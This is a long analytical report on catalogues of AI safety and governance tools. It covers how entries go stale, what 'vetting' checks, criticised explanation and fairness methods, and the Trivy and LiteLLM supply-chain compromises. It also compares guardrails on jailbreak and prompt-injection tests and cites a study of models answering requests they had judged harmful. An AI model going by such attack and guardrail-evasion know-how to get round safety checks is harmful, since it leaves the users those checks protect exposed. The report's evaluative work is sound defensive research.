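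Counterfit, a Microsoft program for attacking machine learning models, shows why this would help. In March 2025, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to Counterfit's code as October 2023. Ten community lists still included it. The OECD's *Counterfit* entry gives 942 stars, 100 more than ecosyste.ms had counted, but no date for the latest change. A developer reading the entry would see that the tool was popular, but would have to visit GitHub to learn that work on it had apparently stopped.

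Longpre and colleagues found a concentration of "standalone, flashy, one-off projects" that people build for credit, which they suggest is one reason so many projects lapse. A researcher gets a publication for releasing a new tool but very little credit for fixing its bugs later.

Commercial products can also change when their makers are bought. Larger security companies have bought at least five former sponsors of OWASP's project, including Lakera (by Check Point) and Prompt Security (by SentinelOne). A buyer may keep a product as it is, merge it into a bigger package or stop selling it, so developers who follow an old entry may find they can no longer buy the product on its own. OWASP describes its landscape as "Updated Quarterly", which should be often enough to catch such changes, but the editions on its page go from one for the second and third quarters of 2025 to one for the second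 quarter of 2026.

When a company closes an online service, users usually have no old copy to fall back on. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored online comments for toxicity, and many researchers used it as a standard measure. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. They found that results had shifted when Jigsaw retrained the model without telling anyone, and argue that researchers should build and run such tools themselves. A copy of ROOST's list on a server run by the Blacksky community still includes both Counterfit and Perspective API, with no warning about Perspective API's future.

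The OECD has lost one of its sources in much the same way. According to its FAQ, it identifies new metrics from the database Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their software and test results. Meta, which owned the site, closed it in late July 2025, according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* by CodeSOTA, a rival service. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that some of the information, including old benchmark tables and links between papers and code, cannot be fully recovered.

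Niels, who works on open-source software at the AI model host Hugging Face, launched a revival of Papers with Code in May 2026, under the same name at a new address (*Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, 2026). The new site had about 3,000 test results in its first week. The FAQ for the OECD's catalogue does not mention the closure or the revival, so it is unclear whether the catalogue now takes metrics from the new site, uses an archive or has stopped collecting them automatically.

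Removing dead entries sooner would help newcomers but do little for teams that already use the tools. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) describes research that found most projects relying on an abandoned JavaScript package never removed or replaced it. They were more likely to do so when the maintainers publicly announced that they had stopped maintaining it. If a catalogue silently deletes an entry, its users get no such announcement. It would be better to keep the page, mark the tool as abandoned, give the date of its last change and suggest a replacement.

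## What vetting checks and what it misses

"Vetting" can mean anything from clicking on a tool's link to testing the tool for months, so a developer learns very little from the word alone. Most catalogue maintainers check that an entry is genuine and fairly described, but they rarely check whether the tool works. Even a thorough check goes out of date.

### Five levels of vetting

Someone vetting a tool can ask five questions, each usually harder to answer than the one before:

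1. Is the entry genuine, and does it describe the tool accurately?
2. Does someone maintain the code, and is it free of known vulnerabilities?
3. Does the method suit the purpose that the makers give for it?
4. Has someone other than the makers measured how well the tool performs?
5. Does anyone know what happened when teams used it on real systems?

The OECD added the AI Bias Auditing Tool, a program for beginners, to its catalogue in November 2026. A user uploads a table of decisions, such as loan applications, and chooses a sensitive attribute (sex, for example) and an outcome (approval). The program then compares the groups' approval rates. A reviewer can confirm in a few minutes that it does this. Checking the code takes more work, because the reviewer has to find out when it last changed and whether it, or the free software library it relies on, has a known security flaw.

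Judging the method takes expertise, because a gap in approval rates may come from bias or from a difference in the applicants' incomes. The program is therefore better for a first look than for a legal finding. To measure performance, a tester could give beginners data with a known bias and count how many read the charts correctly. To measure results, someone would have to track whether lenders' decisions became fairer after they used the program, which could take years.

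A tool can fail an easy check even after passing a harder one. For example, a university group may have measured its tool's performance carefully and then stopped maintaining the code.

Software can do some of this checking. TrustedMCP, another entry from November 2026, assesses the connectors that AI agents use to reach outside tools and data. It grades each one from A to D, based on public signs of how well it is maintained and secured, and shows developers which problem to fix first. The OECD does not appear to grade its own entries this way.

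### Where the catalogues stand

The table places five catalogues on this scale, going by what their keepers say they do.

| Catalogue | What the keepers check | What this covers |
|---|---|---|
| OECD catalogue | Staff review what people submit | The entry |
| UK Portfolio | Officials judge whether a case study is relevant to AI assurance | The entry, in part |
| OWASP landscape | Reviewers check vendors' forms for accuracy | The entry |
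| ROOST's list | Maintainers accept or decline suggested edits | The entry |
| Foundation model cheatsheet | Experts weigh popularity, usefulness and documentation | The entry and, by expert judgement, the method |

None of the five catalogues appears to check every tool for known vulnerabilities or to measure performance. The OECD's two-year removal rule would count as a maintenance check only if it required makers to update the tool itself, and the OECD's popularity filter doesn't help answer any of the five questions. The Trusted AI Commons can't be classified until it opens.

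The UK Portfolio is harder to classify than the table suggests. Its case studies contain the kind of information a reviewer would need to judge a method or its results, but all of it comes from the organisations that submit them.

### "Vets submissions" and "not vetted"

The OECD writes that its Secretariat (its permanent staff) "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity". However, in a disclaimer at the foot of the same page, the OECD describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed".

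A submission is only a description of a tool, so staff can correct a wrong label or remove promotional language without running the software. When someone submits a way of measuring trustworthiness, for example, the OECD asks for a description of up to 1,000 words and at least one link to a website, code repository or publication.

The OECD also says in its disclosures for the catalogue that it asks contributors to verify their own information and does "not independently verify" its accuracy, completeness or validity. Staff who vet a submission for accuracy must therefore be looking for obvious errors and exaggeration. If a company writes that its scanner catches 95% of attacks, staff might delete the figure as advertising or leave it in, but they won't have tested it.

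Few readers will realize this, and many will probably assume that somebody has examined the tools. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have studied what visitors believe about the catalogue. But sellers have good reason to encourage the assumption.

Holistic AI called its tools in the OECD catalogue "approved tools" when it announced their listing. One was a "fully independent and impartial" bias audit, meant to help employers comply with a New York City law on hiring software. The announcement invited readers to book a demonstration and left out the OECD's disclaimer. The wording is defensible because the OECD had accepted the submissions, but a customer could easily conclude that the OECD had examined the audits. That matters because people who buy an audit want assurance from a reliable examiner. The OECD could reduce this confusion by asking companies not to call listed tools "approved".

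### Accurate entries for misused methods

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, examined whether the methods behind such tools suited their purpose. Kaye and Dixon reviewed 18 "AI governance tools", mostly guidance, questionnaires and software from governments and international bodies. Seven of the 18 mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised. One of the seven was the OECD catalogue, which was counted as a single tool, and Kaye and Dixon named 15 entries in it that did so.

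The first method, the four-fifths rule, comes from 1978 American guidelines on hiring. An investigator divides the share of each group's applicants who are hired by the share for the most successful group. A result below 80% generally counts as evidence that the process disadvantages that group. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the employer fails the test.

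The guidelines treat 80% as a rule of thumb because the same ratio can mean different things. With ten applicants in each group, a single hire can decide the result. With 10,000 in each, an employer could hire 5,000 men and 4,100 women and still pass. Toolmakers still built the 80% threshold into software for measuring or removing bias, and people have used it outside hiring and outside the United States. A bank outside the United States that scores 84% learns very little from this about whether its lending is fair or legal.

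SHAP, the second method, explains why a model produced a particular result. It adapts the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing the credit for a team's result among its players. Here, the players are the model's inputs. Kaye and Dixon give the example of a model trained on Californian housing data. For one area, the age of the houses might contribute −0.22 to the prediction and the residents' income +0.92. The model's average prediction plus the contributions of all the inputs equals its prediction for that area.

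These numbers are less exact than they look because they depend partly on which inputs the analyst decides to count. They also describe the model rather than the housing market, so +0.92 does not mean that higher incomes would raise prices by that amount. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP tools could not accurately say what the values represented. Some trusted the tools because the tools were popular.

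LIME explains a single result by making many slightly altered copies of the case, running them through the model and fitting a simple formula to the answers. For a refused loan, it might vary the applicant's income and debts and find that, for applicants much like this one, debt matters most. LIME alters the copies at random, so a second run can give a different explanation of the same refusal. The simple formula can also match a complex model poorly, and researchers have shown that people can manipulate the explanations.

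Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, reported that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws", but Kaye and Dixon's figure of 39% includes tools that only mention one of the methods. Chile's rules for buying AI systems were counted because they name LIME as a possible explanation tool. Yet Kaye singled out the same rules for praise in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, because they let the public body, rather than the vendor, choose how to measure fairness.

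The 15 OECD entries are a similar mixture. IBM's AI Fairness 360 offers more than 70 measures of fairness and ten algorithms for reducing bias, and Kaye and Dixon objected to one of those algorithms. Data Shapley, also on their list, estimates how much each training example helps a model rather than explaining a decision. Kaye and Dixon searched for only three methods, so the 15 entries are weak evidence of how many others have faults.

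Kaye and Dixon found a problem that checking tool descriptions would not catch. An entry on SHAP can be entirely accurate while developers keep using SHAP for jobs it does badly.

### What the OECD has changed

Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the OECD agreed with the concerns but could not vet every tool and did not endorse any. She said it was working on a way for people to report problems with a tool. Dixon, who made the criticism, had helped to create the catalogue.

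The entries have not gained any obvious warnings since then. In April 2024 the OECD described SHAP in two dry sentences about its novel features. By February 2026 it had replaced them with more favourable text that calls SHAP "a theoretically sound approach for interpreting complex models". The new entry also shows 18,717 citations and 11,500 GitHub stars, but no caution about misuse. In December 2025 the OECD's entry *IBM AI Fairness 360* did not mention the four-fifths rule and had no accounts from users.

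The OECD does not appear to have announced the reporting system that Perset described. SHAP's entry has a "Modify this metric" link, but it was already there in April 2024. The disclaimer had not changed by November 2026. The main improvement is that new entries are more careful. For example, the OECD notes that a dataset on the EU's AI Act covers only 14 obligations, some still under review, and is not legal advice.

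Perset's answer is reasonable for a catalogue with hundreds of entries, but it doesn't explain why these 15 have no warnings. Kaye and Dixon had already checked them, and the OECD, which agreed with their findings, could have added a one-sentence warning to each entry in an afternoon.

The UK Portfolio also includes SHAP, through NVIDIA's case study *Explainable AI for credit risk management*. It describes how to apply SHAP to lending on a large scale with "accelerated computing". NVIDIA sells chips for this kind of computing, so it has an interest in SHAP's use. The case study gives more context than the OECD's entry does, but a lender would still need an independent assessment of whether SHAP is suitable.

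### When accreditation rests on promises

Even a catalogue that promises much more than the OECD's can list products with serious faults. The NHS Health Apps Library, which England's health service opened in March 2013, presented its apps as clinically safe and compliant with data protection law. *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps* (Huckvale, Prieto and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the apps protected users' privacy.

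The library held 88 apps in July 2013, and the researchers tested 79 of them over six months. Two people, working separately, tried every feature of each app with invented patient details, then kept using it in case some behaviour appeared only occasionally. They routed the phones' internet traffic through their own equipment so they could read what the apps sent. They also copied the files the apps stored on the phones, and compared the apps' behaviour with their privacy policies.

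Of the 79 apps, 70 sent information to online services. Thirty-five sent details that could identify the user, and 23 of those did so without encryption, so anyone who intercepted the traffic could read them. Four sent identifying details and health information together without encryption. No app encrypted the personal information it stored on the phone. No app sent anything its privacy policy had ruled out, but of the 49 apps that had a policy and sent information, 38 did not describe what personal information they sent.

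The library's privacy check relied heavily on what developers declared. They had to say whether their app transmitted data and, if it did, show that they had registered with the UK's data protection regulator. Registration commits a company to obey the law, but it doesn't show that its app encrypts data. Monitoring each app's traffic for an hour would probably have revealed most of the unencrypted transmissions.

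The researchers did not test any unaccredited apps, so accredited apps may still have been better than the rest. Huckvale told the BBC, in *NHS-approved apps found 'leaking' ID data*, that the findings would not have been surprising for health apps in general. Software developers are also better able than patients to test a product before relying on it. The lesson therefore applies mainly to small teams without security staff, the teams that catalogues are most meant to help.

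The researchers sent details of the vulnerabilities to the library in November 2014. The library closed on 16 October 2015, a month after they published the study, according to UKAuthority's *Service on NHS Choices to be replaced after Imperial College study*. NHS England described the library as a pilot and planned a new way of assessing apps. When it closed, the library had 220 approved apps, The Conversation reported. The NHS asked the apps' owners to remove its logos and references to the library, according to Digital Health News' *NHS health apps library to close* (2015). That stopped them from advertising an approval that no longer existed, but it didn't help patients who had already installed an app because it was approved.

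### When a good tool becomes dangerous

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security. Developers use it to find known vulnerabilities in the software they build, and many run it automatically whenever the code changes. At the start of 2026 it would probably have satisfied most reviewers, since an established security company maintained it and many organisations relied on it.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that attackers then got into the Trivy project in late February. The Trivy team disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its passwords and keys, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a version of Trivy that stole passwords and keys from the people who ran it. The team removed it within hours, but the attackers got back in. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned anyone who had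 downloaded certain copies of Trivy from Docker's site between 19 and 23 March.

One victim was the European Commission, which received the malicious version through its normal software updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used it to reach the Commission's cloud account. They took data from websites that the Commission hosted for up to 71 clients, including at least 29 other EU bodies. The security firm Mandiant put the number of affected cloud environments at more than 1,000 (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*).

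The damage also spread to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that AI developers use to connect applications to AI models. LiteLLM's build process automatically installed the malicious Trivy, and attackers then got harmful code into two versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes. The security company CloudSEK estimated that over 2,500 organisations had been exposed, but did not confirm that each was a victim (SC Media, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, 2026). In October, attackers compromised LiteLLM again, this time with stolen GitHub credentials (Arghire, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, 2026).

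A reviewer who approved Trivy on 18 March would have been wrong a day later. Even a reviewer who knew about the earlier breach might have approved it, since the team had announced a fix. Trivy's popularity gave no protection either and increased the number of victims. The Commission had installed updates, as security experts usually recommend.

Catalogue keepers can't prevent this, but they can make their checks easier to interpret by giving the date of each check and the software version they looked at. CERT-EU advises organisations to verify that updates are genuine, keep a list of the tools their systems depend on and subscribe to security alerts. A catalogue could help with the alerts by letting developers follow an entry and emailing them when something goes wrong with that tool.

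### The cost of stricter vetting

The OECD could hardly test everything it lists. If a specialist needed three days for each tool, the 938 entries of July 2025 would take about 2,800 days, or a year's work for thirteen people. They would then have to start again because the tools would have changed. Many entries, such as training courses and legal checklists, would also need different specialists.

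Toolmakers would bear some of the burden too. *Can you recommend any good STI apps?*, a review of apps about sexually transmitted infections, notes that some certification schemes for health apps were suspended because of problems with data security and feasibility. It also reports fears that regulation would bring bureaucracy, expense and delay. A large company can handle these more easily than a university group or a volunteer with a useful script, so strict entry requirements could push out the small, little-known tools that developers most need help finding.

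Liability is another reason for caution. The OECD states that it cannot be held responsible for problems arising from the links it posts. If it declared a tool safe and the tool then leaked a company's data, that company would have a stronger reason to blame the OECD. A court's ruling would probably depend on the country and on exactly what the OECD had promised. A disclaimer still leaves the risk with the developer, who may be less able than the OECD to test the tool.

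Stricter vetting is most valuable where users can't easily see that a tool has failed. People filling in a poor documentation template will soon notice its faults, but users of a guardrail that misses a tenth of the attacks it should block may not find out until one succeeds. Catalogue keepers with a small testing budget would do better to spend it on widely used guardrails and scanners than to spread it evenly.

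Other improvements would cost much less. A program could check every code repository each night for recent changes and known vulnerabilities. Kaye and Dixon want catalogues to require proper documentation before they publish a tool, covering when not to use it, any test results and who paid for it. Makers would write most of this themselves, so it would still need some checking, but a developer could at least see when a maker had no test results to report.

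Catalogue keepers could also replace the word "vetted" with a statement on each entry, such as "description checked in June 2026, software not tested". Developers would then know how much testing they still had to do, and companies would find it harder to advertise a listing as an approval. The OECD could also test a random sample of 50 tools from its catalogue each year. At three days per tool, this would take one specialist about 150 days and give the OECD its first estimate of how often the tools do what their entries say.

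## Whether listed tools work when tested

A safety tool can "work" in the sense that people find it usable, that it measures or blocks what its makers say it does, or that it makes AI systems safer. Toolmakers have mostly studied usability, and independent researchers have begun to compare how well guardrails perform. There is very little evidence on whether tools make systems safer.

### What toolmakers have tested

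*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviews 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools for responsible AI, which covers aims such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Ten of the tools were software, and most of the others were documentation templates, workshop guides and methods for outside reviews. The researchers picked the 27 for variety from 243 candidates found in a late 2022 search, so their counts aren't representative of responsible-AI tools in general.

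Most of the evaluations tested whether people could use the tool as its designers intended. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed a tool's effectiveness, and only two of those studied it. Both evaluated workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. Hardly anyone had tested whether a tool changed how companies build AI.

Studies commonly had each participant work alone through a prepared exercise with a public dataset, such as American census records from 1994. This works reasonably well for finding confusing menus, but it shows much less about how a tool would be used in a workplace, where a developer who finds bias may have to persuade a manager to delay a launch.

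A tool can also be too easy to use. Some of the 27 tools were meant to make developers reconsider their usual methods, yet evaluators often judged tools by how easily they fitted into those methods. According to one publication, automating an analysis saves time but may leave users understanding less.

Berman and colleagues, all industry researchers, want the field to learn from the US government's What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews studies of teaching methods so that schools can see which have good evidence. Nobody could copy this exactly for AI tools, because a tool may change halfway through an experiment, but schools also change during studies.

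A later review counted how many tools had any supporting evidence at all. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined 226 tools and found signs of validation for 82 of them, or 36%. That leaves 144 with none. (The paper prints 151, which doesn't match its own percentages.)

Even the 36% is generous, because the reviewers accepted a hypothetical case study or a test of the code as validation. Model Cards, a well-known template for describing an AI model, qualified because of two hypothetical case studies. However, the reviewers counted only evidence that toolmakers had published with the tool, and other researchers may have tested some of the 144 since. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that few organisations would look for such studies. An untested tool may do harm if it creates "a false sense of confidence", a danger that the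 World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools* also mentions.

A tool that measures accurately can still fail to make a system fairer. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research on a child abuse hotline where staff made different decisions after seeing the same algorithm output. A fairness toolkit could have measured that output perfectly and missed the unfairness in the staff's decisions.

### Governance tools in use

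In *When Purchasing AI, Chile's Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples*, Kate Kaye (2024) of the World Privacy Forum returns to what happened when Chile's government used such a tool, a template for buying AI systems. Public bodies had to use the template for about a year, and it required an analysis of each system's risks and checks for bias.

Rodrigo Moya manages technology projects at the Chilean agency that hears appeals over medical leave. He told Kaye that the template had forced suppliers to analyse the impact of their systems and given him a necessary push to spend time on ethical questions. He also complained that it put too much weight on price and too little on a supplier's experience.

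This suggests that the template changed what people did, which most evaluations don't measure. But it is one official's account, with no comparison to a similar agency that bought AI without the template, and it doesn't show that the models became fairer. Moya also saw that a fairness test could backfire, because people who want to automate decisions completely can use a good score to argue for removing human judgement.

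Canadian government agencies have had to assess their automated decision systems since April 2019. They answer a questionnaire, each answer earns points, and a higher total brings stricter requirements. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2025) reports that agencies had published 22 assessments by August 2024. One helped immigration lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin affected how a government system sorted applications. That made the system easier to scrutinize, but Kaye leaves open whether the points measure risk properly.

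Kaye (2025) compared tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* and concluded that some faults may appear only once people use a tool in its intended setting. If that is right, even strict vetting before listing would miss these faults, and a catalogue would also need reports from users. The OECD's "use cases" could provide such reports if more people wrote them and included failures.

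### Comparing guardrails

Guardrails are easier to test than templates because a tester can count their mistakes. The tester gives a guardrail a mix of harmful and harmless texts and records its detection rate (the share of harmful texts it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless texts it flags). Both rates are necessary because a guardrail that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate.

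*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and is probably the broadest independent comparison so far. Some systems were specialised guardrails, such as Llama Guard 4, and others were general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.4, which the researchers asked to judge whether a text was harmful. None of the three researchers sells guardrails, and the UK AI Security Institute gave the project a grant.

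The test of ordinary requests used 1,100 harmful ones, in 11 categories from self-harm to cyberattacks, and 300 harmless ones. Separate tests covered harmful replies, requests in disguise (known as jailbreaks) and prompt injection. These are some of the results:

| Test | System | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Qwen3Guard 8B (specialised) | 94.9% | 0.0% |
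| Ordinary requests | gpt-oss-120b (general) | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Replies | Qwen3Guard 8B (specialised) | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Replies | Ministral 3B (general) | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Disguised requests | Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Disguised requests | GPT-5.4 (general) | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard (specialised) | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.6% | 14.4% |

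The best specialised guardrails did as well as the best general models on ordinary requests and replies, and specialised guardrails were typically about five times as fast. No system was best at everything. Lakera Guard, which a company might choose for its detection of disguised requests, also raised by far the most false alarms in that part of the table.

Lakera Guard's false-alarm rate would presumably be much lower than 81.9% on normal traffic. The harmless texts in this test were innocent requests disguised in the same ways as attacks, and Waibl and colleagues counted them as harmless because they were judging intent. Few ordinary customers write like that, and a company might be happy to block anyone who does.

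The researchers also found that a test can easily favour one product. In an early run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of the rest. They became suspicious because they had used another Mistral model to write some of the harmful examples. When they had a different model reword those examples, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A toolmaker who writes both the guardrail and the test could gain a similar advantage unintentionally. Waibl and colleagues also point to an earlier index of 24 systems. Its publisher sells guardrails, and the publisher's own products rank first in most categories.

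Their own comparison is also limited to single messages rather than long conversations, leaves out AI agents carrying out tasks and uses no real traffic. Its 300 harmless requests were clearly harmless, so false alarms were less likely than they would be with borderline questions.

### When most alarms are false

Even if a guardrail detects 95% of harmful requests, most of its flags can still be wrong, because harmful requests are rare on many services. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a guardrail catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would raise 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so under 5% of its flags would be right.

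The same guardrail would look much better in a laboratory test. On a test set of 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests, it would correctly flag 1,045 harmful requests and wrongly flag only 6 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags would be right. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but a much larger share of the test requests is harmful.

The effect of the false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If the system blocks every flagged request, nearly 2,000 harmless requests go unanswered. If an employee spends two minutes on each flag, checking all 2,093 takes about 70 hours. A team in that position might reasonably turn the guardrail off.

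In this example, lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. Raising detection from 95% to 99% would catch four more harmful requests. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.1% would spare about 1,900 harmless ones, and nearly half of the flagged requests would then be harmful. But if the four extra requests were about making a biological weapon, catching them could easily matter more than avoiding those false alarms.

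Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but its true false-alarm rate could still be above 0%. A guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 300. In the example above, such a guardrail would raise 999 false alarms.

Other tests suggest that Qwen3Guard does make such mistakes. *PGuard* (2026), by the developers of a rival guardrail, reports that versions of their guardrail blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless real-world text queries and that two versions of Qwen3Guard blocked more. *Exstill* (2026), also by developers of a rival guardrail, reports false-alarm rates of 17.8% to 29.2% for three competitors, two of them smaller versions of Qwen3Guard. Developers have an interest in making competitors look bad, but harder test items and different versions could also explain much of the gap.

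### What a guardrail adds

A guardrail with low error rates may still make little difference to a particular system. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that, in one case, the same blocking rates lowered the attack success rate by 45 percentage points on one model and by one point on another. A guardrail adds little protection to a model that already refuses nearly all the requests the guardrail would block.

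*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested whether models would answer requests that they themselves had judged harmful. Mistral Large answered more than half of the requests it had correctly judged harmful, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30%. A separate guardrail would therefore probably have helped Mistral Large more. No catalogue can show developers how much a guardrail adds to their own system, but they can find out by running the same test with and without it.

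### What a catalogue should print

Catalogues could at least publish error rates, if they also give the test conditions. Llama Guard 3's error rates, for example, differ between tests. According to *RSafe* (2025), it had a false-alarm rate of 4% on internal benchmarks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that it caught 85% of one set of violations with 9% false alarms, but only 54% of attacks on AI agents with 10% false alarms. All of these figures may be correct, but a catalogue that printed only the 4% or the 85% would mislead a team building an agent.

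The two error rates should also come from the same version and setting, because toolmakers can often improve one by making the other worse. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes retraining a guardrail several times. Changes that helped it catch more disguised harmful requests repeatedly made it block more harmless ones, and vice versa. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrails and found that the balance between the two errors varied widely. Google's ShieldGemma models, for example, wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they let harmful content through. That might suit a children's app but would frustrate users of a medical one.

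An entry for Qwen3Guard might read: "8B version, strict setting. Caught 95% of 1,100 harmful requests and flagged none of 300 clearly harmless ones. Single messages only. Independent test, June 2026." A developer can see from this that the test didn't cover agents or borderline questions. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, also calls for a standard way to report on content filters, because developers struggle to find a filter that meets their needs. Catalogue keepers would not have to run the tests themselves, since they could link to the open leaderboard where Waibl and colleagues publish their results.

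These results go out of date quickly. In July 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues reported that six general models had all beaten five specialised guardrails. GPT-4 did best, catching about 87% of harmful requests with 1.5% false alarms. By June 2026, Waibl and colleagues, including Mariaccia, found that the best specialised guardrails did as well as the best general models on ordinary requests. It is hard to tell how much the guardrails had improved, because the tests had also changed. In 2025 the researchers judged attack detectors, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, on plainly worded requests too, while in 2026 they ran each specialised system only on its main job. Even so, a developer who still relied on the 2025 ranking could end up with a slower system that was no more accurate.

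New versions don't always improve both detection and false alarm rates. On disguised requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 14.4% of harmless texts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and caught about as many harmful ones. GPT-5.4 also raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2, but its detection rate fell from 90.5% to 86.4%. Attackers change their methods too, and they can study a public test as easily as toolmakers can. A catalogue could therefore mark a score as out of date whenever the toolmaker releases a new version, or after a year if none appears.

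## How AI teams find, choose and abandon tools

A guardrail protects people only if a team installs it and keeps it running, however well it scores in tests. There is hardly any public evidence that catalogues lead teams to do this, because the organisations that run catalogues publish very little about who uses them. Studies of people who work with fairness toolkits are more informative, and suggest that teams' difficulties often start after they have found a tool, when it turns out not to suit their model, their data or the way their company makes decisions.

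### What catalogues reveal about their own use

The OECD does not appear to have published how many people visit its catalogue or click through from a listing to the tool. The nearest thing to usage data is its collection of use cases, which are reports from users. According to the OECD's *Submit a use case* page, each report should explain how somebody used a tool for a specific goal in a given context, such as reducing bias in a system that detects disease. The OECD links the report to the tool's entry as practical guidance for others.

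The OECD catalogue displays 20 use cases for its tools, but there may be more because its lists show 20 items at a time. Even 100 use cases would be only about one for every nine tools.

Many of the 20 do not fit the instructions. Going by their titles and summaries, about nine describe a company's own product, service or policy. For example, the job board InfoJobs explains how it scores how well a candidate matches a vacancy, and the British Standards Institution describes assessments it offers to firms preparing for the EU's AI Act. Others are demonstrations, such as a "sample scenario" in human resources. The best match is probably the story of a software developer who used Google's What-If Tool to find errors in a health care model. No title mentions a guardrail or a vulnerability scanner.

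Many well-known security tools have no use case listed in the OECD's catalogue. The field was empty in the entries for *Mindgard*, the *HiddenLayer AISec Platform* and Meta's *Purple Llama*, and in two entries for the *garak* scanner. In all, it was empty in at least sixteen entries. These are not a random sample, so they don't show what share of the catalogue lacks use cases.

An empty use-case field means that nobody has submitted a report, but the tool may still be in use. The OECD's *PyRIT* entry has no use case, yet according to its description, Microsoft uses PyRIT to compare successive versions of a product and protect it better against prompt injection.

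Most users have even less reason to write a use case. Writing one takes an afternoon and probably needs a manager's permission, and the company gets little in return. A firm that found bias in its own product may not want to publish that, and a security team may not want attackers to know which scanner it relies on. Companies with something to sell do have a reason to publish. The use cases submitted will therefore tend to be favourable, and will almost never come from a team that tried a tool for a month and gave up.

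The OECD also has a list of "metric use cases". Those it added in autumn 2025 appear to be research papers, including one on tracking several moving objects in video, so they shouldn't count as evidence that anyone uses the tools.

### Toolkits for a lone engineer

For *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), Wong, Madaio and Merrill looked for toolkits as a developer seeking help might. In May and June 2021 they searched Google for phrases such as "AI fairness toolkit" and checked recent research papers. They found 57 candidates and chose 27 to read closely, 16 of which were produced by technology companies.

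They wanted toolkits that people used but had no way to confirm this, so they relied on hints: whether practitioners had put a toolkit on their own lists, how high it ranked in the search results, and whether outsiders had contributed to its code. One of the three also worked in industry and knew what some teams there used. They dropped seven toolkits that seemed to have few users.

Audit-AI, a bias-testing library from the data science team at the hiring company pymetrics, was one of the tools that passed. Its OECD entry had no use case, so here too the catalogue left out existing signs of use.

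Wong and colleagues found that most of the toolkits treated ethics as technical work that an individual engineer or data scientist does on a model. Many also recommended consulting the people the system would affect, but hardly any explained how to find them or what to do if they objected. One toolkit recommended "power-aware" community engagement but gave no method for it. Another called for bringing in a neutral researcher without explaining what would make a researcher neutral.

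The toolkits were also designed as if their users could change the system. Wong and colleagues review earlier studies that give reason to doubt this. In those studies, pressure to ship quickly discouraged data scientists and engineers from raising ethical concerns, and companies often had no structure that made anyone accountable for addressing them. An engineer in such a company can choose a suitable tool, run it correctly and get an accurate result that nobody acts on.

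This analysis covers what toolmakers wrote, so it can't establish how users behaved. A toolkit that offers no help with office politics might still work well in a company where managers already care about the result. But the omission matters for catalogues, which mostly describe what a tool does and which skills it requires. A developer choosing between two bias tests would also benefit from knowing that one needs the legal department's cooperation. The OECD's template has a field for "people involved", which would suit this information.

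### What a toolkit changes

*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring a toolkit's effect on its users. The researchers interviewed 30 people who build machine learning models in fields such as health care and finance, with 2 to 15 years' experience. Eleven had already used Fairlearn, a free fairness library from Microsoft, and nine had used IBM's AI Fairness 360.

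In the interviews, participants who already knew one of the toolkits did one modelling task and explained their choices, which took about an hour. The others did the same task, took a tutorial on a toolkit and then did a second task. This let the researchers compare newcomers before and after the tutorial, and people who used a toolkit with those who did not.

The toolkits made participants more aware of fairness methods and more likely to use them, but did not make them think more about harms outside those methods. For instance, someone building a hiring model might learn to compare selection rates for men and women but never ask whether the applicants' data should have been collected or whether a model should make the decision. Balayn and colleagues also saw a risk that people would treat the fairness check as a box to tick and stop thinking about its limits.

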